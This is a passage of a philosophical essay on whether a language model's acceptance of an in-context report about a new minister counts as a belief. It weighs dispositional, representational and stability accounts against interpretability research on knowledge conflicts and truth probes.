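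Flores also excludes attitudes that change only through associative learning. Such learning takes repeated experience, whereas a single piece of evidence can be enough to end a belief. Training a language model looks more like associative learning, since it makes many small adjustments to the weights, but one report in the context is enough to produce a change.

Murray Shanahan argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that language models lack the ability to update beliefs appropriately on evidence from the world. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) first reply that many people are dogmatic or biased and still have beliefs. This is true, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that having beliefs requires only the ability to update them, since a dogmatic person may have that ability and not use it.

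Their second reply is a conversation with ChatGPT. A user describes a bag of 1,000 marbles, of which 999 are large and red and one is small and blue, and picks one at random. ChatGPT says that it is 99.9% confident that the marble is red. When the user adds that the marble is small, ChatGPT's confidence falls to 0%, which is correct:

$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{small}) = \frac{P(\text{red and small})}{P(\text{small})} = \frac{0}{1/1000} = 0.$$

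Its answer is then only that the marble is "highly likely" to be blue, which is too cautious. Cappelen and Dever respond to the complaint that the model has merely received more text by saying that being told something is a way of encountering a new fact. Our own contact with the world is also indirect, because it goes through our sense organs.

The marbles are good evidence that a model can revise a view it formed earlier in the same conversation. They are weaker evidence about the minister, because ChatGPT had no view about the bag before the user described it, whereas in the minister example the report has to overcome an answer that comes from training.

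Whether a model's revisions are rational also depends on how well they follow the evidence, and the record is mixed. *Same Answer, Different Future* found that one of the models it examined, Gemma-3-12B, shifted its continuation of a sequence against new evidence in the prompt format used, so it failed Helton's requirement that a revision go in the right direction. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that models tend to change an answer when the support for it is withdrawn, even if the answer is still justified.

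*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how easily beliefs give way in 12 models, using claims about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. It counts a claim $P$ as believed if the model gives it a probability above some threshold $\tau$. If $N$ is the set of claims that the model doesn't disbelieve, the stability of $P$ is the share of them that leave $P$ above the threshold when the model takes them as given:

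$$\text{stability}(P) = \frac{\left|\{x \in N : \Pr(P \mid x) > \tau\}\right|}{|N|}.$$

If 80 out of 100 such claims leave $P$ above the threshold, its stability is 0.8. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject area, less stable beliefs moved more under repeated challenge than more stable ones that started with similar probabilities.

Mistakes like Gemma's don't show that a model lacks the capacity Flores describes, because capacities can fail. A model that gave way equally to every challenge would more plausibly lack it, but the stability results suggest most of these models don't do this. How far they move depends partly on how the claim fits with other things they accept. But a user can challenge an answer without giving any reason against it, so a model that changes its answer when challenged isn't always responding to evidence.

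## How long must a disposition last to count as a belief?

The readiness to name B can meet Helton's condition and still disappear ten minutes later, when the user closes the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this loss to human forgetting, but the comparison helps them only if a state that lasts ten minutes can be a belief. Philosophers who think that beliefs are dispositions are likely to have an answer, because they have to say which dispositions count as beliefs.

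### What the dispositional accounts require

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) quotes Gilbert Ryle's description, from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells people that the ice is thin, objects when they deny it and draws conclusions from it, and is also prone to skate warily, shudder and imagine disasters. Ryle's list includes no minimum duration for these dispositions, and a belief about ice need not last longer than an afternoon.

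According to Schwitzgebel's (2008) summary in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Ruth Barcan Marcus holds that to believe that P is just to act as if P obtains, in the right sorts of circumstances. Stalnaker's version also takes into account what the person wants and what else they believe. Neither account has a condition about time, so someone who, for ten minutes, acts as if B is the minister whenever it matters meets both accounts' conditions for belief during those ten minutes.

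Schwitzgebel's own account starts from what he calls a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a given belief. If Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, he will tend to say so and to offer some to a thirsty guest (behavioural dispositions). He will also tend to conclude that there is beer in the house (a cognitive disposition) and to feel surprise if he finds none (a phenomenal disposition, meaning one that concerns conscious experience). Joe has the belief if he matches the stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter to whoever is asking. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and some failures to match don't count against him, such as keeping quiet about the beer because he doesn't want to share it.

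People who match only part of the stereotype for a belief may be in between believing and not believing. Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and realises at once that he needs another route. But on each of the next two mornings he drives towards the closed bridge. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that Ben believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't. Once we have described how Ben is disposed to act, think and feel, there is no further fact about what he really believes.

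Ben looks rather like a language model whose user pastes in the report on Monday and opens a new conversation on Tuesday. In another example from the same paper, someone hears that John has replaced Georgia as head of the department. A whole set of dispositions changes at once, so that they now take questions about promotion and forms for signature to John. Schwitzgebel finds this speed amazing, but then recalls that only yesterday he set off down the corridor to find Georgia.

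### Is there an implied minimum?

None of these accounts gives a minimum duration, but parts of Schwitzgebel's might imply one. He distinguishes being prone to do something from having a tendency to do it. A vase can be prone to break without ever breaking, but Jamie was a Bible reader at college only if he read the Bible on several occasions. Schwitzgebel suggests that belief may be more like a tendency. If so, a belief would have to last long enough to show itself more than once. That requires no particular length of time, and the model has already had three occasions by the end of t2, since it has named B, written to B and redirected the invitation.

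He also argues that believing isn't a short event. A runner stops running when her workout ends, but Armando, who believes that New York City may not exist in 200 years, doesn't stop believing it when he thinks about something else. The model's readiness to name B also continues between replies, so it meets the argument's requirement, however soon it ends. The argument would count against the model if it had only the activations that carry "B" during a single reply.

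Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief*, which applies his account to language models, comes closest to stating an explicit requirement. He thinks full belief involves conscious experience, so for machines he defines a substitute that leaves consciousness out. A model has this substitute for the belief that P if it consistently affirms P when asked, often relies on P where relevant, rarely denies it, and draws straightforward conclusions from it. These dispositions must also be "relatively stable" unless new evidence against P turns up.

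The disposition to name A easily meets that last condition, since it holds across fresh conversations and changes only when the report arrives. The disposition to name B is stable during the conversation but then disappears, although nothing has counted against B. Whether this breaks the condition depends on the word "relatively", which Schwitzgebel leaves vague on purpose. The failures he complains of are much quicker. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and it answered iron and then cobalt within a single reply, which is unstable on any reading of the word.

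In the 2008 paper, Schwitzgebel also discusses very short beliefs. He imagines meeting Jerry at a party and forgetting his name within a minute, and considers whether he believes, as he says hello, that the man's name is Jerry. He points out that dispositions can be fleeting, since twigs are fragile when frozen, and a computer may for a few seconds be in a state in which pressing one key would crash it. So perhaps he briefly has all the dispositions that go with believing the man's name is Jerry. He keeps this point in a note in the version published in 2010, and adds that Ben may be shifting back and forth between believing that the bridge is closed and being in between believing and not believing it.

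Schwitzgebel isn't sure, however, whether he believed that the man was Jerry. Suppose someone in the hotel lobby pointed across the room and asked for the man's name. Schwitzgebel is disposed to get it right if we imagine him with the name still fresh in his mind, but not if we imagine his mind back in its usual state. The facts don't determine which we should imagine, so he treats it as a practical choice. We can say he believed the man was Jerry if we want to know whether he suspected an impostor, but we should say something more careful if we want to know whether he has committed the name to memory.

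The two verdicts on the model also depend on what we hold fixed. The model is disposed to say B while the report is in its context, and A once the context is emptied. A user deciding whether to trust the letter the model is drafting needs to know the first disposition, and a company deciding whether to retrain the model needs to know the second.

### Having a belief and being disposed to form one

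Robert Audi's "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994) distinguishes already believing something, without having it in mind, from being disposed to form the belief. Someone who has never considered whether the transport minister is under four metres tall will agree at once if asked, but may have had only a disposition to form that belief until the question came up.

The difference between having a belief and being disposed to form one doesn't depend on duration, since someone can be disposed to form a belief for a lifetime without ever forming it, or hold a belief for less than a minute. So a disposition doesn't count as a belief just because it lasts a long time. Even at t0, the weights dispose the model to name B if someone shows it the report. This disposition is as permanent as the disposition to name A, yet nobody would say that the model believes at t0 that B is the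 minister.

Someone could also use Audi's distinction to question whether the model has the belief at t2. The model computes each reply from text that includes the report, so perhaps it forms the belief afresh each time rather than already having it, like a man who can't remember his appointments and looks each one up in a diary. Whether this description is fair depends on whether the context is part of the believer or part of its surroundings.

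Representationalists draw the line differently, because they think a belief has to be stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Against Dispositionalism*, hold that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that the generalisations about how beliefs are acquired, stored and changed determine which relations these are. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, use storage to explain the in-between cases. If you can recall an old friend's name only with a prompt, the name is still stored but has become harder to retrieve. On one of their explanations, Ben has stored the belief that the bridge is closed but fails to access it when he is half asleep.

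On this view, the model at t3 is not much like Ben. Seeing the bridge brings Ben's belief back because it was there all along. In a new conversation, the model can't access B because it has nothing about B stored. But storage can be brief, and neither paper's case against dispositionalism requires it to last a minimum time. A representation of B that lasts for ten minutes, and guides reasoning and action throughout, would still be stored during that time.

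### Lasting and holding up

People call a belief stable when it lasts a long time, and also when it holds up as more information comes in. These are different properties. Hannes Leitgeb's theory, which he set out in *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014), concerns the second. Leitgeb, in *The Humean Thesis on Belief*, puts the central idea in a few words: belief corresponds to "stably high degree of belief". In a simple version with a threshold of one half, a claim $X$ is stable if

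$$P(X \mid Y) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } Y \text{ that is consistent with } X \text{ and has positive probability.}$$

A rational person then believes the strongest stable claim and whatever follows from it.

An example shows what this adds to high probability. Mira and Tomas both give a probability of 0.8 to the claim that A is no longer the minister. Mira has two possible successors in mind, while Tomas has eight.

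| | Mira | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| A is still the minister | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Someone else is | B 0.5, C 0.3 | Eight people, 0.1 each |
| Probability that A has gone | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lowest it can fall while remaining possible | 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 | 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.33 |

The worst news for Mira is that B turned the job down. That leaves C and A, and she still thinks A has probably gone. If Tomas learns that seven of his eight candidates turned it down, he should think A is probably still there. So Mira believes that A has gone and Tomas doesn't, although they started with the same probability.

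The definition sets no minimum duration. All the probabilities belong to one moment, and $Y$ ranges over things that Mira might learn, not over later times. If her probabilities had this pattern for one minute, she would have a stable belief for one minute. A belief can also end through forgetting, which formal theories of belief tend to set aside. The agents in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* are ideal and never forget anything, and how probability theory should treat lost evidence is a separate problem.

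Leitgeb's condition is also compatible with Smith's test. It requires a belief to persist only through information consistent with it, and the news that B has replaced A contradicts the belief that A is the minister. That belief could therefore be stable up to t1 and still disappear when the report arrives.

### Measuring stability in language models

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, from September 2026, replaced Leitgeb's yes-or-no condition with a score, the share of other claims that leave a belief above the threshold. The researchers estimated probabilities from the models' activations instead of asking the models for them. They fed in statements about cities, medicines and words, and trained a classifier, known as a probe, to tell from the activations whether a model treated a statement as true, false or neither. The "neither" statements were about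 invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. To estimate the probability of $P$ given $x$, the researchers fed in a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and trained a second probe to read the result.

The average stability of a model's beliefs was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. How strongly a model held a claim predicted, by itself, less than half of the variation in stability (in the median model, 46% for cities, 47% for words and 39% for medicines). Much of the rest seems to be more than noise, because the same claims tended to be unusually fragile in different models. Some of that agreement could come from the method, since all the models were tested on the same statements with the same kind of probe.

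Less stable claims tended to move slightly more under challenge. A model judged each claim true or false, and a simulated user then disagreed with it three times. Among claims of similar probability, the less stable ones moved more by a median of 0.011 to 0.026 on a probability scale, depending on the subject. The 95% confidence interval for this difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, and entirely below zero in one.

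There are other reasons not to rely on the exact scores. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classes as beliefs. With three classes, it can be as low as a third, so some of these beliefs are weaker than the word suggests. The models have between 3 and 72 billion parameters and were released between February 2024 and March 2025, so they are old and mostly small by current standards. The paper also warns against treating stability as a merit, since a model that kept an error despite all evidence would score very well.

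The researchers measured each claim without any earlier conversation, so their scores describe what the weights produce in a fresh context. The definition would work just as well for a model that has already read something. If $c$ is the report about B and $N_c$ is the set of other claims that the model doesn't disbelieve after reading it, the score becomes

$$\text{stability}_c(P) = \frac{\left|\{x \in N_c : \Pr(P \mid x, c) > \tau\}\right|}{|N_c|}.$$

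Suppose that $N_c$ contains fifty claims, for instance that A gave a speech yesterday, that some websites still list A as minister and that parliament is in recess. If the model still treats B as the minister whichever claim it takes as given, its belief about B scores 50 out of 50. Closing the conversation doesn't lower that score, because the score doesn't depend on what happens later. So a belief can be completely stable in Leitgeb's sense within a single context.

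A belief can also be long-lasting but fragile. The most fragile belief in a model's weights lasts as long as the firmest one, since both stay there until somebody trains the model again.

### Amnesia and fading corrections

Human cases are a good test of whether we ordinarily expect a belief to last. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most kinds of lasting memory after brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953. Brenda Milner, a psychologist who studied him for decades, reported that he was very upset to hear that his favourite uncle had died. He then forgot, and sometimes asked when his uncle was coming to visit. Each time he heard the news again, he was just as upset.

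It is hard to deny that Molaison believed his uncle was dead while he was grieving for him, and that he later believed his uncle was alive, though no new evidence had brought that belief back. The model goes through the same sequence from t0 to t3. Milner also observed that Molaison once kept the number 584 in mind for about fifteen minutes by working out sums that led back to it, then lost it within a minute or so of turning to something else. He could remember the number for as long as something kept supplying it, which is also how the model retains B.

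Someone who thinks beliefs must persist can answer that Molaison's belief was of a kind that normally lasts and that only an injury cut it short, whereas the model's revisions end with the context because of how people build and use it. But healthy people also discard beliefs all the time. A driver notices a red car to the right and loses track of it a few seconds later, which Schwitzgebel remarks may be a good thing. If the driver believed the car was there, a belief can be short-lived without anything having gone wrong.

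Factual corrections fade more slowly. In *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (2017), Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky explained to people why some common myths were false. Belief in the myths dropped, then gradually rose again. Carey, Guess and colleagues reported in 2022 that fact-checks about Covid-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada reduced false beliefs at first, but the effect had gone by later surveys. We would normally say that these people changed their minds and then returned to their old beliefs, which is what Goldstein and Levinstein want to say about the model.

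The comparison is weaker in other respects. People usually forget only in part, and even profound amnesia can leave traces. In 2010, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel showed sad films to patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new memories, and the patients still felt sad after they had forgotten the films. At t3 the model has no trace of the report. It also loses the report all at once, when the context ends, whereas people forget through gradual decay or distraction. And someone who has forgotten a correction may end up unsure, while the model goes back to naming A as confidently as it did at t0.

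The model's change of mind can be restored more fully than Molaison's knowledge could, which counts in the model's favour. If the user saves the conversation and reopens it a month later, the software sends the earlier messages again and the model names B. People could restore Molaison's knowledge of his uncle's death only by telling him again. Reopening the conversation is arguably a way of telling the model again too, but it also restores everything the model had concluded and written since.

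### Plans

The best argument that a disposition must last to count as a belief starts from what beliefs do for us. Kelly (2018), in *Stability and Partiality in Hume's Moral Philosophy*, describes Louis Loeb's reading of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. On that reading, stable beliefs steadily influence thought, feeling and action, which lets us form interests and plan for the future. "Momentary" or "loose" ideas can't do this.

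Suppose the user spends a week organizing a conference and starts a new conversation each day. On Monday, with the report in its context, the model invites B. On Thursday, without the report, it prints a place card for A. If a human assistant did this, we would doubt that they had ever taken in the news. Ben lapses in the same way when he forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and when he persuades his wife to collect the dry cleaning although his new route goes right past the shop. A disposition that can't support the rest of a plan lacks much of what makes beliefs worth having, and on this argument it isn't a belief.

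Hume may not support a conclusion that strong. As Kelly presents Loeb's reading, stability explains when a belief is justified, so an unstable belief would be unjustified but still a belief. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise* says Loeb also treats steadiness as part of what belief is, but suggests that he had to work hard to find this view in Hume.

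The best argument against the requirement is that how long a state lasts depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose someone reads the report, takes in that B is the minister, and dies of a heart attack a minute later. That person still believed that B was the minister. So the requirement would have to be about how long a state would have lasted without interference, rather than how long it actually lasted. The driver's belief about the red car is a counterexample to that version, because it would have disappeared within seconds anyway.

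Plans don't set a minimum duration either, because they can be any length. The driver plans to stay out of the other lane for the next few seconds, and the belief about the red car lasts long enough for that. At t2 the model has to write to B and keep A off the guest list, and it stays ready to treat B as the minister until it has done both. That readiness doesn't last long enough for a week of conference planning, just as the driver's belief wouldn't help in finding the red car that evening.

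## Is the old belief gone, or only masked, while the correction is in view?

At t2 the model writes to B and no longer treats A as the minister, but its weights would still lead it to name A in any other conversation. The report may be masking the disposition to name A, or the disposition may be gone until t3. If it is only masked, the old belief fails Smith's test on the strict reading, which requires the state itself to go. Philosophers have worked out how a masked disposition differs from a lost one in simpler objects, such as glasses and keys, and researchers have looked inside language models for traces of the old answer.

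### Glasses, wires and keys

On a simple account, an object $x$ is disposed to give response $R$ to stimulus $S$ if and only if it would give $R$ if it received $S$:

$$D(x) \leftrightarrow \big(S(x) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} R(x)\big),$$

where the boxed arrow means "if this happened, that would happen". This account gives a quick answer at t2. The model would say B if asked about the minister, so it has no disposition to say A.

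But the account fails for masked dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass that lands on foam. Mark Johnston's *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992) uses the similar case of a glass packed for shipping. Alexander Bird's *Dispositions and Antidotes* (1998) describes cases in which the stimulus arrives and something then interrupts the process leading to the response. For example, someone who swallows poison and quickly takes an antidote survives, but the poison was still lethal.

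Bird's description suits t2 well. The question is the stimulus, naming A is the response, and the report interferes somewhere between the two.

A disposition can also disappear just when something triggers it. In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), C. B. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, attached to a live wire. When a conductor touches the wire, the device instantly cuts the power, so the wire is live only while nothing touches it. The device changes the wire itself, whereas packing a glass leaves it as fragile as before. If the report changed the model in the way the device changes the wire, the old disposition would be absent at t2 rather than masked.

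The disposition to name A in fresh conversations depends on the weights, though, and the report doesn't change them. This is true even though, as Dherin and colleagues found, a context has the same effect on a block's output as slightly different weights would. Similarly, a packed glass behaves, when dropped, like a glass made of tougher material, but the packing hasn't changed the glass.

Jennifer McKitrick argues in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that some dispositions depend partly on an object's surroundings. A key has the power to open a certain front door. If the owner changes the lock, the key loses that power, although the key itself hasn't changed. It would be odd to say that the key still has the power and the new lock is masking it. If the old belief is a disposition that depends on the model's context in the same way, then it is gone, not masked, while the correction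 is in view.

The glass and the key both stay the same while their surroundings change, but we still call the packed glass fragile and no longer say that the key opens the door. "Fragile" describes how a thing behaves in ordinary handling, and packing is a temporary exception. "Opens this door" refers to a particular door, so it stops being true when the lock changes. The model's tendency to name A in fresh conversations is like fragility and survives at t2, while its readiness to name A in this conversation is like the key's power and is lost. The theory of dispositions allows for both, so we need some other reason to identify the belief with either the tendency or the readiness.

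One such reason is that evidence differs from ordinary masks. A witness who says "B" because of a threat may still believe that it was A. The threat affects what the witness says but gives no reason to think that B is true, whereas evidence does give such a reason. If evidence counted as a mask, a belief would be masked whenever forgetting the evidence would restore it. Henry Molaison, a patient who repeatedly forgot his uncle's death, would then have had a masked belief that his uncle was alive even while he grieved for him, which seems wrong.

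The news changed Molaison only for a short time, and the report changes the model's activations for a short time too. Someone who identifies the belief with a disposition in the weights can correctly reply that the news changed something in Molaison's brain, while the report changed nothing in the weights. But that difference matters only if the activations and the context aren't part of the believer.

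Animal psychologists know a similar effect, called renewal. Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles reported in 1979 that rats that had learned to fear a signal in one chamber, where a shock followed it, lost the fear when they met the signal without shocks in another. The fear returned when they met the signal in the first chamber again. Renewal is a major reason for thinking that presenting the signal without shocks, known as extinction, leaves the original learning in place and adds new learning tied to the setting. The old fear therefore looks masked in the second chamber. But the rat stores the new learning in its brain, while the correction about the minister is stored only as text. The rat may also be right in both chambers, since the signal may predict a shock in one and not the other, whereas B is the minister in every conversation.

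### Does the old answer still form inside the network?

Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for a clash between what a model learned in training and what it reads in its context. In a typical experiment, the model reads that the capital of Poland is London and then has to name Poland's capital. Most of the claims in these experiments are false, and a sensible reader would resist them, so the results are an imperfect guide to how a model responds to a true report, such as one about a new minister.

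The report could lead the model to answer B in two ways. The question might call up A as usual, with B then outweighing it, or the report might prevent the model from recalling A at all. In both cases the report acts as an antidote to the disposition in the weights. In the first case, the model has active representations of both answers at t2, while in the second it actively represents only the new answer and retains the capacity to produce the old one.

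When the prompt doesn't conflict with what the model learned in training, recall has two main steps. At the tokens that name the subject, the small networks in the early and middle layers add information about that subject to the activations. Attention then carries the relevant fact to the last token, where the answer appears. Each attention layer has many separate units, called heads, which carry different information.

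Early work placed the conflict in the second step. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) distinguished "memory heads", which bring the trained answer to the last token, from "context heads", which bring the answer in the context. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same head can do both. In Gemma-2b, a small Google model, they ranked context heads by their effect when one sentence contradicted the training. Two of the top four had the opposite effect when a longer, coherent passage did so. They also analysed a simplified model with two layers, which gives the trained answer if

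$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and the contextual answer otherwise. $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the model attends to the word supplied by the context and to the subject of the fact, while $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it then promotes the corresponding answers. One set of weights can produce either answer, depending on the balance.

An intervention by Li and colleagues gives the best evidence of masking. Gemma-2b answered 78.1% of questions correctly on average, across six kinds of fact. When a coherent passage supported a false answer, it gave the true answer 0.2% of the time. The researchers ran the model twice on the same text, saving the outputs of a few attention heads on the first run and adding scaled versions of them on the second. Accuracy rose to 73.4%, with the false passage still in the context. Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 0.2% with the false passage and rose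 to 83.0% with the intervention.

The researchers had chosen the heads using four examples about capital cities, so the adjustment couldn't have contained information about which sports various athletes play. Yet it raised Gemma's accuracy on that subject from 0.0% to 91.9%. The facts must have come from the weights, and the processing of the false passage must have kept them out of the answer. Gemma wasn't necessarily recalling them all along, though, because the adjustment may have restarted the recall.

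Another method, the logit lens, converts a layer's activations into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) applied it to the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B in a task where the labels on worked examples led the model away from the correct answer. The correct answer was readable almost 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11, but 0% of the time by layer 14. With ordinary examples, it was still readable 49% of the time at layer 14. Here the right answer forms and the model then loses it. But the model had to classify an example rather than recall a fact, and a pattern of labels is hardly evidence about the world.

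*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) applied the logit lens to 31 models and found that, for recalled facts, the trained and contextual answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network. This is consistent with the two answers competing late, but also with the trained answer being suppressed early. The study could have missed early suppression because it looked only at the last token, and recall starts at the tokens that name the subject.

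Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, examined those earlier tokens in models that accept both text and images. They gave each model a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, then asked about it by name or by picture. They kept only facts that the model could recall without the false statement. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the answer it had learned in training in 2.2% of cases if the question named the building and in 83.0% if it showed a picture. The gap varied widely between models and kinds of fact, and it was small in the larger Gemma-3-27B.

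To explain the gap, the researchers measured how far a model preferred the trained answer $y_p$ to the contextual answer $y_c$:

$$M = \log P(y_p) - \log P(y_c).$$

Researchers switched off the small networks at the subject's tokens, five layers at a time, in three models. This moved the models towards the contextual answer with pictures but had much less effect with names. The weaker effect suggests that, with names, these networks were already contributing little to the trained answer.

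Next the researchers blocked attention from the subject's tokens to the false statement. When the subject was named, the models shifted strongly towards the trained answer. The shift mostly disappeared when the researchers also held the small networks' outputs at their normal values. So the statement normally works by suppressing recall in those networks. The models need more layers to identify a subject from a picture, and by then the statement no longer suppresses recall. When the researchers fed later layers' versions of the picture, which identified the subject better, back into the first layer, the models gave the trained answer almost as rarely as they did for names.

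The minister example resembles the cases with names, so this is evidence that the old answer hardly forms at t2. The evidence is indirect because the experiments measure effects on the final answer, and some trace of A might form without affecting it.

When a model reasons at length before it answers, the old answer does seem to appear. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, took activations from the reasoning and inserted them into a second run of the model, which had to describe them. Their score for an answer $b$ over a stretch of reasoning $g$ is

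$$BD(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\psi$ is 1 if the description of the activation $h_i^\ell$, at token $i$ and layer $\ell$, mentions $b$, and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting the new answer's score from the old one's shows which dominates. These are the median differences for factual questions, and a positive number favours the old answer:

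| What the context contains | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the rival answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The rival answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same, credited to an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, credited to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |

The preference for the old answer weakened more when the source was reliable than when it was unreliable, as it should if the model is responding to evidence. Llama's positive scores probably come from runs where it kept the old answer, since the new answer dominated in runs where either model adopted it. The researchers could also find activations carrying the losing answer and amplify them. This shifted the models' preferences in the intended direction on 66.7% to 85.4% of factual questions, although these figures count any such shift, even if the final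 answer stayed the same.

A model can actively represent the old answer without believing it. For example, it has to represent A to write "I used to think it was A, but the report says B." Averaging over the whole stretch of reasoning reduces this problem but can't remove it.

If the old belief is gone, irrelevant changes to the context shouldn't bring it back in the model's answers. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording the question could change the rate of trained answers by up to 95 percentage points. Inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question made some Ministral-3 models give the contextual answer less often, by up to 38.8 points. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of the same filler raised the rate from 29% to 93%. This looks more like a belief that was masked than one that was lost and regained. However, the claims were single unsupported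 sentences, and a coherent supporting passage made all 31 models more likely to give the contextual answer.

The old belief might also show up in reasoning. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave models problems that required several steps of reasoning from a counterfactual premise, and found that the models often relied only on what they had learned in training. *Task Matters* (2025) found that contradicting trained knowledge made every model perform worse on all tasks except those that needed no knowledge. A model at t2 might name B as the minister when asked, then suggest that the user mention the minister's well-known views, which are A's.

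The order of events also matters, because the model has already named A at t0 and that answer is in the context when the report arrives. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that in such cases models resist the context more when the trained fact is well known. Llama followed the context 84.6% of the time for the facts it held least firmly and 53.8% for those it held most firmly. This finding concerns whether the report displaces A, and leaves open whether A is then gone or only masked.

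### Does the model still mark the old claim as true?

A reader can think of A's name while knowing that A has left office. So it would help to know whether the model still treats "A is the minister" as true, not only whether it still represents A. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four standards for counting an internal representation of truth as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

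| Standard | What it requires | What it would mean at t2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs | After a reliable report, it marks B as the minister and A as not |
| Coherence | It fits together across negations, combinations and rewordings | It also marks "A is not the minister" as true |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | A method developed on cities also works on ministers |
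| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing the mark changes who gets the letter |

None of the standards is enough alone. Earlier researchers had trained a probe that distinguished true sentences from false ones with more than 80% accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested the method on sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probe had probably learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in its training examples. To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can alter it. If shifting the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend a newspaper for keeping off the rain, the model was relying on that representation.

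The four standards apply at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein don't settle how a model's beliefs at different times should relate, though they allow that models may update beliefs temporarily in context. A representation could therefore meet all four standards for A at t0 and for B at t2.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested the standards with probes on whole layers and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Altering their activations along the direction the probe found reliably changed their behaviour, as the use standard requires. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found a direction that was consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single heads.

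A model's internal mark of whether an answer is correct also seems to affect whether it takes the answer back. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models tend to retract answers they internally mark as incorrect, even when the mark is wrong. Steering a model towards "correct" suppressed retraction, and steering it towards "incorrect" strongly promoted it.

Context can move the mark. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that models take context into account when they represent a sentence as true or false, but that irrelevant context also has a sizeable effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed the mark through whole conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each answer filled in, and trained a probe to tell factual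 answers from non-factual ones. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q}\big[\phi(q,a^+) - \phi(q,a^-)\big].$$

It is positive when the model represents the factual answers as more factual, and negative when the order has flipped.

Lampinen and colleagues' first probe failed a simple check. When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for false answers, the margin became negative. The probe may have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true. The researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data so that the new probe would find a representation that the game did not reverse.

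Even with the new probe, the margin flipped in two longer conversations. In one the model discussed its own consciousness, and in the other it promoted the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The margin flipped only for questions related to the conversation and stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

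Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role, and doubt that its knowledge or beliefs changed more fundamentally, even though the old claim no longer counts as true inside the model. When they had it argue both sides of whether it was conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side it was on. A story clearly presented as science fiction had much less effect. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the margin a good way back, though not above zero. By contrast, the forum post *When role playing do models believe what they say* reports that role-play changes what models say without shifting their underlying beliefs.

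The flip may instead be an error in the probe's reading. The probe was trained on the model's activations mostly in short contexts, and a long conversation might change how the model represents truth on that topic, so that the probe misreads it. The stable margin for general questions is evidence against a change across all topics, but not against one limited to the topic discussed. The researchers also took their measurements after the answers were in the text, and say they couldn't verify whether the representation caused anything, so it is unclear whether the representation meets the use standard.

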